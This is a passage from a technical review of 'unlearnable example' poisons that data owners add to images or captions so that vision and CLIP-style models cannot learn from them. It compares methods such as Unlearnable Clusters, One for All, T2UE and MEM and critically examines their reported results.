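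Gradually varying a single poison gives better evidence. As Wang and colleagues raised the augmentation strength in AUE from 0 to 0.6, the alignment gap rose from 0.14 to 0.27, the uniformity gap rose from 0.07 to 0.34, and SimCLR's accuracy fell by 31 points. All three changed in the expected direction at every step.

However, all of these accuracies come from a poisoned probe, which fails precisely when clean features lie far from poisoned ones, so a strong correlation is to be expected even if the clean features are excellent. AUE and TUE have similar alignment gaps, 0.27 and 0.30, but a clean probe helps against AUE and not against TUE. An untrained network would have poor features even with both gaps close to zero, because it should treat an image and its faintly altered copy almost alike. The gaps measure a mismatch between clean and poisoned features, which can occur with or without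 damage to the features.

Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, in *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense*, measure the mismatch more directly, as the cosine similarity between an image's clean and poisoned features. Averaged over seven poisons, it was 0.70 for supervised training, 0.79 for supervised training with SimCLR-style augmentations, and 0.86 for contrastive training. Strong augmentations alone therefore account for a little over half of the improvement. But they did not stop poisoned images of the same class from collapsing together. The similarity within a class stayed at 0.78 to 0.79 under supervised training with either set of augmentations, and fell to 0.47 only with contrastive training. An average over seven poisons is a poor measure of the effect of those built to beat contrastive training, such as CP.

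### The mutual-information account

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* argues that the usual explanation of label-based poisons is incomplete. That explanation treats the noise as a shortcut that even a linear classifier can learn. But linear classifiers trained on several poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 still reach over 30% accuracy on clean images, while deep networks fall to about 10%. How easily a linear classifier fits the noise also hardly predicts how much damage the noise does. The paper instead proposes that effective poisons reduce the mutual information between clean and poisoned features.

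Write $Z$ for the features of a clean image and $Z'$ for those of its poisoned version. Their mutual information is

$$I(Z,Z')=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right],$$

which is zero if knowing one tells you nothing about the other, and grows as one predicts the other better. It is very hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of dimensions. The paper therefore projects the features onto 2,000 random pairs of directions, estimates the mutual information of the resulting single numbers from histograms, class by class, and averages. Three other estimators, applied after the same projection, gave different values but a similar trend.

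For a supervised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimated mutual information was 0.712 on clean data, 0.640 with error-minimising noise, 0.587 with adversarial poisoning and 0.497 with the paper's own poison, MI-UE. The rank correlation between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy was 0.78. But this covers only ten kinds of noise, including random noise, which isn't a poison, and MI-UE, which was built to lower mutual information. Without those two, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.57 over eight poisons.

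The same tendency appears as networks get deeper. Error-minimising noise lowered the estimate by 0.037 and accuracy by 7 points for a linear classifier, and lowered the estimate by 0.072 and accuracy by 70 points for a ResNet-18.

The theory behind this is an upper bound on the error:

$$R_{\mathcal{D}}(f)\ \le\ R_{\mathcal{D}'}(f)-4I(Z,Z')+4H(Y)+\tfrac12\,d(Z,Z')$$

Here $R_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $R_{\mathcal{D}'}$ are the classifier's risk on clean and poisoned data, $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, and $d$ measures how different the two feature distributions are. The theorem assumes that:

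- the clean features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution;
- the poison adds a further Gaussian shift to them, with at least a certain spread;
- the features of a half-and-half blend of the clean and poisoned images have at least as much entropy as the average of their separate features.

Even if all of that holds, lower mutual information only raises a ceiling. It permits a high error without forcing one. The ceiling is also very high to begin with. For ten equally common classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2, so if the risk is an error rate, which cannot exceed 1, the bound rules out nothing until the mutual information passes roughly 2.05. (The measured values of 0.5 to 0.7 can't be put into the formula, because they describe projections and not whole feature vectors.)

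High mutual information doesn't guarantee success either. In the dog and cat example, each poisoned pair of numbers determines the clean pair exactly, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. But the layer trained on poisoned images still gets everything wrong.

One of the paper's own experiments fits the account poorly. Under ordinary training, error-minimising noise lowered the mutual information by 0.072 and accuracy by 70.3 points. Under adversarial training, it lowered the mutual information by almost the same amount, 0.073, but accuracy by only 0.5 points.

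The best evidence for the mutual-information explanation comes from lowering mutual information directly. When the paper added a penalty on it to the computation of error-minimising noise, the estimate fell from 0.640 to 0.534, and the trained network's accuracy fell from 24.2% to 15.6%. The same change to adversarial poisoning lowered accuracy from 11.2% to 10.0%. MI-UE aims to lower mutual information indirectly, by making the poisoned features of each class as similar to one another as possible, because a second theorem shows that tight clusters lower an upper bound on it. MI-UE reduced accuracy to 9.95%, the lowest figure in the comparison. Deliberately lowering mutual information therefore seems to be a good way to make supervised poisons, whether or not it explains why they work.

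Little of this evidence involves contrastive training. The paper tests a version of MI-UE with strong augmentations against SimCLR, which reached 52.8% accuracy on that version and 56.3% on TUE, but it does not measure mutual information in those encoders. It is untested whether CP lowers mutual information and whether that would explain the damage.

### Counting the layers that still learn

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, watch the training run instead of the finished features. Their reasoning is that if data is truly unlearnable, the network's weights should soon reach a flat region, where small changes hardly affect the training loss. For the weights $\theta_l$ of one layer at a given point in training, they define Sharpness-Aware Learnability as the largest change in loss that a small nudge $v$ to that layer can cause:

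$$\mathrm{SAL}(\theta_l)=\max_{\|v\|\le 0.05}\ \big|L(\theta_l+v)-L(\theta_l)\big|$$

A layer counts as still learning if its value is above a threshold set by a training run on clean data. The Unlearnable Distance is the average number of such layers during training on poisoned data, divided by the average during training on clean data. Despite the name, a lower ratio means the network learns less.

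For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average was 3.32 with clean data, 0.62 with error-minimising noise (a distance of 0.187) and 5.44 with adversarial poisoning (a distance of 1.639), even though the two poisons left the network with similar accuracies of 26.5% and 29.9%. Ye and colleagues conclude that a network trained on adversarial poison still learns, but learns the wrong things, and that such data isn't truly unlearnable.

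This agrees with the clean probe, which recovered 70.0% after adversarial poisoning and 39.6% after error-minimising noise. The two measures don't agree on the other poisons that both groups tested. The one-pixel shortcut, which sets one pixel to the same colour in every image of a class, has the lowest distance on CIFAR-10, at 0.157. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recovered 47.7% from networks trained on it, more than from error-minimising noise.

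The measure also depends heavily on the network. Replacing the ResNet-18 with a vision transformer raised the distance for error-minimising noise from 0.187 to 1.573 and lowered it for adversarial poisoning from 1.639 to 0.584, which reversed their order. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the one-pixel shortcut had a distance of 1.430 while test accuracy was 3.3%. These results are less surprising because the measure uses only the training loss, which can respond strongly to a layer that is learning only noise. Ye and colleagues tested neither contrastive poisons nor contrastive training.

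They also tried label-based poisons on networks that learn several tasks at once from the same pictures, such as classifying the scene, estimating depth and dividing the image into regions. The poisons did little harm to any of the tasks, even scene classification, so they seem to have failed in this setting altogether. The result therefore doesn't show that a poisoned encoder keeps features for tasks the poisoner didn't target.

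## 2023–2025: Using image–text models to poison images without class labels

A poison made for one set of labels can still work when the trainer uses a different set. For example, if the images of each dog and cat breed carry their own pattern, a network trained to distinguish dogs from cats can still use the patterns, because each one occurs only with dogs or only with cats. But a pattern shared by all dogs doesn't help a network distinguish beagles from poodles, so the network has to learn features of the animals themselves.

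*Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) tested four label-based poisons on CIFAR-10, including error-minimising noise and adversarial poisoning. They worked well when the poisoner used the CIFAR-10 labels, but stopped working when the poisoner used labels predicted by an ImageNet classifier and the trainer used the CIFAR-10 labels.

### One pattern for each cluster

The paper's own method replaces classes with groups that it finds in the images:

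1. The poisoner passes every image through a pretrained encoder, the surrogate, and keeps the feature vectors.
2. K-means clustering sorts the vectors into $p$ groups, 10 by default. It assigns each vector to the nearest of $p$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. Each cluster gets the centre of another cluster as its target. Cluster 1 moves towards cluster 2, cluster 2 towards cluster 3, and the last towards the first.
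4. For each cluster, the poisoner trains a small generator network from scratch. It turns a fixed input of random numbers into one perturbation, which every image in the cluster shares.

The generator for cluster $C_i$ minimises

$$\sum_{x\in C_i} d\big(f_s(x+\delta_i),\ \mu_{g(i)}\big),\qquad \delta_i=G(\sigma;\theta_i),$$

where $f_s$ is the frozen surrogate, $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the target centre, $d$ is a distance, and $G$ is the generator with weights $\theta_i$ and fixed input $\sigma$. This is close to targeted adversarial poisoning, with clusters in place of classes and one shared pattern in place of a perturbation per image. The loss contains no label.

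The surrogate is either a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet or CLIP's image encoder. The argument for CLIP is that it learned from captions rather than a fixed list of classes, so its features should separate more kinds of content. The CLIP version does not use the text encoder.

The perturbation budget is 16/255, twice the usual one. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the poisoned images. For the two label-based poisons, the poisoner used labels predicted by the surrogate. The last column uses the first hundred classes of ImageNet.

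| Poison | Pets | Cars | Food | Scenes (SUN397) | ImageNet, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 67.2 | 79.0 | 43.1 | 77.8 |
| Error-minimising noise | 53.0 | 54.4 | 75.5 | 38.5 | 74.2 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 50.9 | 51.9 | 75.1 | 38.5 | 73.8 |
| Unlearnable Clusters, ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 33.6 | 55.3 | 20.4 | 54.8 |
| Unlearnable Clusters, CLIP | 4.7 | 4.7 | 19.1 | 3.9 | 39.8 |

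CLIP is the better surrogate. On Pets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, poisons made with CLIP lower the classifier's accuracy to close to the 2.7% expected from guessing.

The ImageNet column casts some doubt on the comparison with the older poisons. The surrogate had trained on ImageNet, so its predicted labels should mostly match the true ones, and the label-based poisons should have worked. Fowl and colleagues had reduced accuracy on the full ImageNet to 1.45% with half the budget, but adversarial poisoning left accuracy at 73.8% here. Wrong labels can't be the main reason, so the paper's versions of the older poisons were probably weak for some other reason too.

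### What changed labels do to the clusters

To simulate trainers who choose their own labels, the paper relabelled Pets with 5 to 37 classes. It used a language model, BERT, to turn the breed names into vectors, then merged breeds whose vectors were close together. Accuracy stayed near chance for every number of classes, with either surrogate. The number of clusters also made little difference once there were at least ten.

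These new labels always merge old ones by meaning. An encoder trained on ImageNet or on captions groups pictures in much the same way, so the test is easy.

It is surprising that ten patterns can poison 37 breeds. A network that used only the pattern could predict at most ten breeds, one per pattern, and if the breeds were equally common, it would be right at most 27% of the time. But the trained network reached 100% accuracy on the poisoned training images and over 60% on test images with the noise added, compared with 62.3% for a network trained and tested on clean images. It must therefore have learned to tell breeds apart within a cluster, in a way that fails when the noise is missing. This looks more like the mismatch between clean and poisoned features described for adversarial poisoning than a plain shortcut. A probe trained on clean images would help settle this, but the paper doesn't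 include one.

The paper also reports training SimCLR on the poisoned Pets images. It plots the result without giving numbers and claims only that cluster-wise noise prevents this use "to certain extent".

For a more realistic test, poisoned car pictures were uploaded to two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Baidu PaddlePaddle, and the fastest training option was chosen on each. The test is more realistic because the poisoner doesn't know what network or augmentations these services use.

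| Poison | Azure | PaddlePaddle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 | 83.7 |
| Error-minimising noise | 44.1 | 44.4 |
| Unlearnable Clusters, ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 31.0 |
| Unlearnable Clusters, CLIP (ResNet-50) | 27.0 | 25.8 |
| Unlearnable Clusters, CLIP (vision transformer) | 22.5 | 11.5 |

On PaddlePaddle, even error-minimising noise made for the wrong labels lowered accuracy by 39 points. More than half of the damage there does not depend on clusters, and may come simply from the strength of the noise.

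Later groups found the method weaker. *T2UE* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 79.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 90.3% for clean images, and found that the training loss fell much as it does on clean data. CIFAR images are much smaller than the images the method was designed for, which may partly explain the weaker result.

### One generator for any picture

Unlearnable Clusters requires the whole image collection at the start and a new generator for every cluster. *One for All* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a single generator $G$ on ImageNet and applies it to any image without retraining. The generator takes an image $x$ and its CLIP image embedding $E_I(x)$ and returns a perturbation, so the published image is $x'=x+G(E_I(x),x)$.

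During training, the targets come from text. The poisoner looks up which concepts lie closest to a picture in CLIP's shared space and which lies furthest away. The generator then minimises

$$d\big(E_I(x'),E_T(\hat t)\big)-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k} d\big(E_I(x'),E_T(\tilde t_j)\big),$$

where $E_T$ is CLIP's text encoder, $\hat t$ is the most dissimilar concept, $\tilde t_1,\dots,\tilde t_k$ are the $k=5$ most similar ones, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. For example, suppose a dog picture lies at distance 1.0 from the most dissimilar concept and at an average of 0.7 from the five closest. With $\lambda=1$ the loss is 0.3. If the noise swaps the two distances, the loss is −0.3.

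The noise probably predicts labels even though the loss does not require it to, because pictures of similar things have similar vectors and so tend to get similar targets.

Chen and colleagues used the usual 8/255 budget and tested on datasets not used to train the generator. They also merged each dataset's labels into 20 groups by clustering the label names' embeddings from CLIP's text encoder. The table gives a ResNet-18's percentage accuracy with the original labels, then with the merged ones.

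| Poison | Pets | Flowers | Cars | Food | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 / 42.2 | 84.5 / 75.7 | 40.4 / 57.0 | 65.5 / 63.0 | 50.4 / 56.1 |
| Contrastive Poisoning | 15.3 / 23.5 | 58.2 / 55.9 | 5.9 / 20.7 | 26.5 / 33.6 | 25.1 / 39.7 |
| Unlearnable Clusters | 13.8 / 19.5 | 62.3 / 62.3 | 7.3 / 20.0 | 47.8 / 43.7 | 34.2 / 41.6 |
| One for All | 3.1 / 7.2 | 15.2 / 29.6 | 6.7 / 19.2 | 17.2 / 19.2 | 16.0 / 28.7 |

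One for All produces the lowest accuracy in nearly every case. With the original labels, the exception is Cars, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small number of cars in ImageNet and to a resizing step. Merging the labels weakened the poison and raised accuracy on all five datasets, but part of the rise occurs because random guessing is right more often with 20 classes than with a hundred or more.

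The merged labels favour One for All because they are defined in the same space in which its generator was trained to move images. The older methods also had to be adapted for the comparison. Contrastive Poisoning (CP) has no generator, so Chen and colleagues blended its ImageNet perturbations to get enough for the new datasets. CP's large effect on a supervised network suggests that they used its class-wise form, which needs labels.

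The attack is weaker on small images because the generator takes 224-by-224-pixel inputs, and resizing CIFAR images to that size loses detail. One for All reduced accuracy by 58.5% on CIFAR-10 and 70.1% on CIFAR-100, less than CP and TUE did. The attack is also weaker against models that start from pretrained weights. In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights still reached 72.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 poisoned this way.

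### Noise from a description alone

Someone without a graphics card would have to send their photographs to a service that adds the noise, which would expose the pictures they want to protect. T2UE (Text-to-Unlearnable Example) avoids this. The owner sends a text description, the service returns a perturbation, and the owner adds it to the picture on their own computer.

Ma and colleagues built the generator from a network that originally drew pictures from text. CLIP's frozen text encoder turns the description $T$ into a vector, which sets the scale and shift of the generator's layers, and a random vector $z$ adds variety. Training uses the captioned photographs of the MSCOCO collection and minimises

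$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}\big(\{f_I(x_i+G(f_T(T_i),z))\},\ \{f_T(T_i)\}\big),$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. Only the generator changes.

T2UE pushes images in the opposite direction from One for All. One for All moves a dog picture away from "dog", as adversarial poisoning does. Like error-minimising noise, T2UE makes the picture match its own caption better than it already did, so that a new model can match the two using the noise alone. Both methods use a frozen CLIP model, whereas error-minimising noise retrains its surrogate.

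In the main test, Ma and colleagues trained CLIP-style models from scratch on poisoned photographs with unaltered captions. They then gave each model a clean photograph and checked whether a correct caption was among its top ten.

| Poison | Needs the image | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | Tiny-MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.7 | 49.3 | 33.3 |
| Error-minimising noise | Yes | 7.9 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
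| Adversarial poisoning | Yes | 14.3 | 39.7 | 7.4 |
| T2UE | No | 11.6 | 18.2 | 7.4 |

T2UE's noise, which is generated without the image, significantly harms models trained on it, but ordinary error-minimising noise harms them more on all three datasets. The gap is largest on Flickr30k, where keeping the image private weakens the poison most. Tiny-MSCOCO is the easiest of the three for T2UE because it comes from the same collection as the generator's training data.

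Owners describe the same picture in different words, so Ma and colleagues also tested T2UE with captions from a captioning model. They conclude that it still works, but the models trained on clean images in that experiment were already so inaccurate that poisoning could hardly make them worse. On Flickr8k, models retrieved a correct caption 5.4% of the time after training on clean images and 5.6% after training on poisoned ones.

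The result is stronger against supervised training. With fixed text templates, which give one pattern per class, a ResNet-18 reached 10.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on CIFAR-100, about chance level. With varied templates, it reached 13.8% and 1.8%. CIFAR has no captions, so the descriptions presumably had to name the class, which would supply the same information as a label.

When a fifth of CIFAR-10 was left clean, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 68.4%. Ma and colleagues interpret their results on mixed data as evidence that partial poisoning also works, but they don't report how well a network performs when trained on the clean fifth alone.

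### Class names as the target

In *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* (NeurIPS 2025), Li, Cai and colleagues openly go back to using labels. They train one network, the Versatile Transferable Generator, on a labelled dataset to produce noise for any picture in a single pass.

The first is ordinary error-minimising noise: the generator lowers a surrogate classifier's cross-entropy on the perturbed images. The second is a learned augmentation that changes the style of the images, so that the noise also works on pictures unlike the training set. The third, Perturbation-Label Coupling, ties the noise to the names of the classes:

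$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}}=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(S_{i,y_i})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(S_{i,k})}$$

$S_{i,k}$ is the similarity between two vectors, one that an encoder produces from the $i$-th perturbation and one that a frozen text encoder produces from the name of class $k$. $B$ is the batch size and $K$ is the number of classes. Li and colleagues call this contrastive learning, and the loss has the form of InfoNCE. It is also a classification loss computed on the perturbations, because the candidates are the class names and the correct one is the label.

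The poisoner needs labelled images and class names to train the generator, but can then use it on images without labels. An image from a new class presumably gets noise like that of the training classes it most resembles. Li and colleagues tested the generator across changes of style, classes, resolution and network. They report accuracy at the level of random guessing on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house-number images, even when the classes being poisoned differed from those used to train the generator. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) independently tested the simplest case and reports 16.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The poison therefore works slightly better than error-minimising noise, which gave 18.5%, but accuracy remains above the 10% expected by chance.

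### Where the labels enter

A poison made without the trainer's labels still needs categories of some kind, and each method gets them from somewhere.

| Method | Needed to build it | Needed for a new picture | Source of the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable Clusters | The images and a pretrained encoder | The picture, to find its cluster | Clusters of image features |
| One for All | ImageNet pictures, CLIP and a list of concepts | The picture | The concept list |
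| T2UE | Captioned pictures and CLIP | A description | The description |
| Versatile Transferable Generator | Labelled pictures and class names | The picture | The labels and their names |

Liu, Zhao and Liu (2026) point out in *MUGEN*, a paper on poisoning graph data, that One for All and the Versatile Transferable Generator both rely on text descriptions of concepts or classes during optimisation. This is easy to miss in One for All because Chen and colleagues write that they choose among "all the available text embeddings provided by CLIP". CLIP provides an encoder, not a list, so someone has to choose the words. That choice determines which differences between pictures the noise can follow. For example, a list with "beach" and "mountain" but no words for people would suit an owner if a trainer sorts the pictures by place, but could do little if the trainer sorts them by face.

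Unlearnable Clusters with CLIP comes closest to being label-free because it uses no text at any step, but the captions used to train CLIP still partly determine which images count as similar. With the ImageNet surrogate, the categories come from a thousand human-made classes.

It would help the owner to know how well the poison's categories predict the trainer's. Merging labels by the meaning of their names is a mild test of this. A harder test would use pictures labelled in two unrelated ways, such as by person and by place, and build the poison from one set of labels and train on the other. The relabelling tests in Unlearnable Clusters and One for All don't do this.

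### Tasks other than classification

A trainer may use the pictures for a task other than classification. In *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) train a noise generator against several vision tasks, each with its own surrogate and loss, in the hope that the noise also works on tasks the generator wasn't trained on. They use no text, but the surrogates need annotations for their tasks.

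Simply lowering the loss on one task after another tends to produce noise that suits those tasks only. Each update of their generator therefore includes a rehearsal:

1. The poisoner splits the known tasks at random into two halves and picks a task from each.
2. A trial step changes the generator's weights $\theta$ so that the noise lowers the first task's loss $L_1$.
3. The poisoner measures the second task's loss $L_2$ with the trial weights, $L_2(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_1(\theta))$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and computes how to change the original weights so that this loss falls too.
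4. A step in the opposite direction measures how sharply $L_1$ rises nearby. The poisoner prefers weights where it rises slowly, because these should cope better with unfamiliar pictures.
5. The real update adds up the three gradients.

Qu and colleagues tested the noise at a strength of 8/255 on indoor pictures from the Taskonomy dataset. UnSeg is an earlier generator that lowers the task losses without the rehearsal. Segmentation is scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions. Inpainting, which fills holes in a picture, is scored by how far the results are from real images. More damage means lower numbers in the first two columns and higher numbers in the last two. Random noise of the same strength changed every score only slightly.

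| Poison, and the tasks used to build it | Segmentation | Scene recognition (%) | Keypoint error | Inpainting distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 71.0 | 3.1 | 59.3 |
| CUDA (class-wise blur) | 41.0 | 68.1 | 3.3 | 63.9 |
| UnSeg, interactive segmentation | 36.6 | 68.9 | 4.9 | 61.5 |
| Qu and colleagues, interactive segmentation | 21.5 | 45.2 | 16.5 | 80.4 |
| UnSeg, segmentation, detection and pose | 9.2 | 61.9 | 5.5 | 62.7 |
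| Qu and colleagues, segmentation, detection and pose | 7.5 | 33.0 | 22.5 | 133.2 |

The rehearsal matters most for tasks that the generator didn't train on. The generators in the last two rows both trained on segmentation, and they damage it about equally. On scene recognition, which neither trained on, UnSeg lowers the score by 9 points and the newer method lowers it by 38. CUDA does little damage on any of the four tasks, like the poisons that Ye and colleagues tested on several tasks at once.

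Inpainting is the closest of the four to label-free training, since the missing part of the picture serves as the answer. It is also the hardest to interpret, because a network that learns to fill holes in poisoned pictures may also learn to reproduce the noise, which would lower its score even if it represented the scene perfectly.

So the poison harms tasks other than classification, but these results don't show that it damages a network's features for those tasks. Qu and colleagues train a new model on the poisoned images for each task and don't test its features with a probe trained on clean data.

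*MTL-UE*, a 2025 generator for networks that learn several tasks at once, takes the opposite approach to the unknown task. It builds label information and a learned vector for each class into the generator. This suits a dataset owner who knows the annotations, but someone posting a photograph would have to guess both the tasks and the classes.

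## 2024–2026: Poisoning image–caption pairs

People who post a photograph usually post some words with it, and a CLIP-style model learns from both. T2UE perturbs only the photograph. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, alter the words too, and two methods from 2026 apply similar ideas to models that answer questions about pictures. (This is a different Liu from the one behind Transferable Poisoning.)

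Little has been published on poisoning image–caption pairs. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it afterwards, but names only two error-minimising methods for image–text data: T2UE, and Multi-step Error Minimization (MEM) by Liu and colleagues.

### Why captions weaken noise in the image

Error-minimising noise can be adapted to image–caption pairs just by replacing the classification loss with CLIP's matching loss. Untargeted adversarial poisoning can be adapted in the same way. The targeted form is harder to adapt because it needs a wrong class for each image, and it is unclear what the wrong caption should be. Noise made without a surrogate model, such as the synthetic clusters of Yu and colleagues, doesn't work on image–caption pairs because it assigns one pattern to each label and the pairs have no labels.

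The lack of class labels also weakens the methods that do carry over to image–caption pairs. In CIFAR-10, 5,000 training images share the label "dog", so the noise can push all of them in one direction, and a network has only ten such directions to learn. Flickr30k has 29,000 training photographs with five captions each, or 145,000 captions in total. Even two photographs of dogs can have very different captions, if one dog is running through snow and the other is sleeping beside a child. To lower the loss, the noise has to push each image towards its own captions, which are scattered across the feature space. Liu and colleagues argue that this link between noise and text is much harder for a model to learn than a link between noise and a label.

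Poisoning image–caption pairs also differs from poisoning SimCLR, where both views of an image contain the same noise and the encoder can match noise with noise. An unaltered caption contains no noise, so the image noise must carry information about the caption's content, and the text encoder must still extract that content from the caption. Adding a pattern to the text as well removes this difficulty.

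### Noise in the image and a prefix in the caption

MEM adds a few words to the front of each caption and optimises them together with the image noise:

$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}_{(I,T)}\Big[\min_{f}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}\big(f;\ I+\delta,\ T\oplus t\big)\Big]$$

Here $I$ is an image, $T$ its caption, $t$ the words added to the front of the caption, and $T\oplus t$ the result. Liu and colleagues call the added words a trigger, but this report calls them a prefix to avoid confusion with backdoors. The problem has three levels because the model $f$, the noise $\delta$ and the prefix $t$ all change to lower the same loss. The prefix has to differ between pairs, because if every caption began with the same three words, those words couldn't help a model match captions to images.

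The poisoner starts with a prefix that just repeats "the" or "a", and then goes round three steps:

1. With the noise and prefixes fixed, the poisoner trains a surrogate CLIP model on the altered pairs. Its image encoder is a ResNet-50.
2. With the model and prefixes fixed, PGD changes the noise within the usual budget of 8/255.
3. With the model and noise fixed, a search replaces the words of each prefix.

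The loop stops when the loss falls below 0.01.

Before each noise update, MEM shuffles the captions within the batch but leaves every prefix with its own image. Without the shuffle, the noise would partly fit the wording of the true captions, and the scattering problem would return. PGD then lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(f;\ I+\delta,\ S(T)\oplus t)$, where $S(T)$ is the shuffled caption. A picture of a dog in the snow might now be paired with its own prefix followed by a description of a bride. Only the prefix still belongs to the picture, so the noise has to match the prefix.

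Words are harder to optimise than pixels. A pixel can move by one step, but there is nothing halfway between "snow" and "river". MEM uses HotFlip, a method from earlier attacks on text models. A text encoder represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector called its embedding. HotFlip computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding $e_i$ and uses it to estimate how the loss would change with each possible replacement $e'$:

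$$(e'-e_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$$

Suppose each embedding had two numbers instead of hundreds, with the current word at (1, 0) and a gradient of (0.5, −0.2). Replacing the word with one at (0, 1) would change the loss by about $-1\times0.5+1\times(-0.2)=-0.7$. A replacement at (1, 2) would change it by about −0.4, so the first looks better. We can score the whole vocabulary this way with a single gradient calculation.

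HotFlip's estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a word is a large change, so its scores are used only to shortlist words. A beam search then goes through the prefix from the first position to the last, tries the shortlisted words at each position, computes the actual loss on the current batch, and keeps a few of the best partial prefixes.

Liu and colleagues test prefixes of three and five words, which they call MEM-3 and MEM-5. Their example from MS-COCO reads "Conde matsu grinding a man and two dogs in the snow".

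This only loosely fits the term "clean-label". The true caption still appears word for word and is understandable, but the caption serves as the label in CLIP's training, and the poisoner has changed it in a way any reader would notice.

To get more natural prefixes, Liu and colleagues restrict the search to words that the language model BERT predicts. The same caption then begins "There he saw a man and two dogs". The restriction makes the attack less damaging. The median rank of the correct caption, where a higher number means a worse model, falls from 412 to 365 on Flickr30k and from 1,705 to 1,356 on MS-COCO. The added words may pass as clumsy writing, but they still change the caption.

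### What the prefix adds

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on fully poisoned collections. They then had each model rank all the test captions for each clean test image. The table gives the median rank of a correct caption.

| Training data | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58 | 12 | 5 |
| Untargeted adversarial poisoning | 110 | 26 | 5 |
| Error-minimising noise | 117 | 197 | 1,213 |
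| MEM-3 | 304 | 412 | 1,705 |
| MEM-5 | 308 | 445 | 1,883 |
| Random ranking | 727 | 711 | 3,419 |

MEM does the most harm on every collection, though the models still rank captions better than chance. Adversarial poisoning has little effect on the two larger collections. As with contrastive poisoning, without labels, lowering the loss works much better than raising it.

The gap between MEM and error-minimising noise is smaller than it looks, especially on MS-COCO. Hit@10 on that dataset, the percentage of searches that put a correct match among the first ten, falls from 65.1% with clean data to 1.7% with error-minimising noise. It is also 1.7% with MEM-3, and 0.8% with MEM-5. A model that finds a correct caption in under 2% of searches is already useless, so the difference between ranks of 1,213 and 1,883 would matter little to an owner.

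Error-minimising noise is more effective on larger collections. Its median rank is 16% of the random one on Flickr8k, 28% on Flickr30k and 35% on MS-COCO. Liu and colleagues attribute this to captions being more densely packed in larger collections, which lets neighbouring images share a direction of noise. This fits their account of why scattered captions weaken the noise, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of density. All models trained for 32 passes, so those on MS-COCO, which has about fourteen times as many training images as Flickr8k, also took many more steps. The clean model was also far more accurate on MS-COCO, which left more room for its accuracy to fall.

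Ma and colleagues re-ran some of these methods as baselines for T2UE and found that image-only noise was even stronger. On Flickr30k, error-minimising noise raised the median rank to 315, compared with 11 for a clean model. Liu and colleagues' figure of 197 therefore probably understates what image noise can do alone, which weakens the case for changing captions.

Ma and colleagues also applied MEM's image noise without its prefixes, and the poison had almost no effect. The median rank on Flickr30k was 12 with noise made for three-word prefixes and 13 with noise for five-word ones. On Flickr8k it was 92 for both, against 91 with clean data. This is unsurprising, because the shuffling step trains the noise not to depend on the rest of the caption.

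MEM does more damage than error-minimising noise while both the image noise and the caption prefix are in place, but almost none once the prefix is removed. Ma and colleagues argue that ordinary text processing could remove or paraphrase the prefixes. A trainer who replaced web captions with cleaner, machine-written ones would remove them even without suspecting poison. An owner who expects this would be better off with plain error-minimising noise, which needs no prefix.

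Liu and colleagues also tested whether the poison works on other networks. On Flickr30k, a ResNet-101 trained on pairs made with a ResNet-50 had a median rank of 404, and a ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, had 343, compared with 10 and 9 after clean training. The poison clearly transfers, but it is hard to say how much weaker it becomes, because the transfer table is inconsistent with results reported elsewhere. Its caption gives the method as MEM-3, but its ResNet-50 figures for both Flickr collections match those reported for MEM-5. Its MS-COCO figure, 1,086, matches neither method's.

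### The face study

Few people would train a CLIP model from scratch on a few thousand photographs, so Liu and colleagues also tested MEM on models fine-tuned from OpenAI's released CLIP weights to recognise particular people.

The experiments used PubFig, a set of 58,797 photographs of 200 public figures. CLIP could already recognise many of these faces, so each person got a new name and captions written from templates. The poisoner used a pretrained ResNet-50 CLIP model as the surrogate. The trainer fine-tuned for ten passes at a low learning rate, then tried to match one held-out photograph of each person with the right name. The figures are Hit@10 percentages.

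| Fine-tuning data | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained weights) | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Clean | 80.7 | 85.3 | 94.0 |
| MEM-3 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 93.3 |
| MEM-5 | 8.7 | 12.7 | 91.3 |

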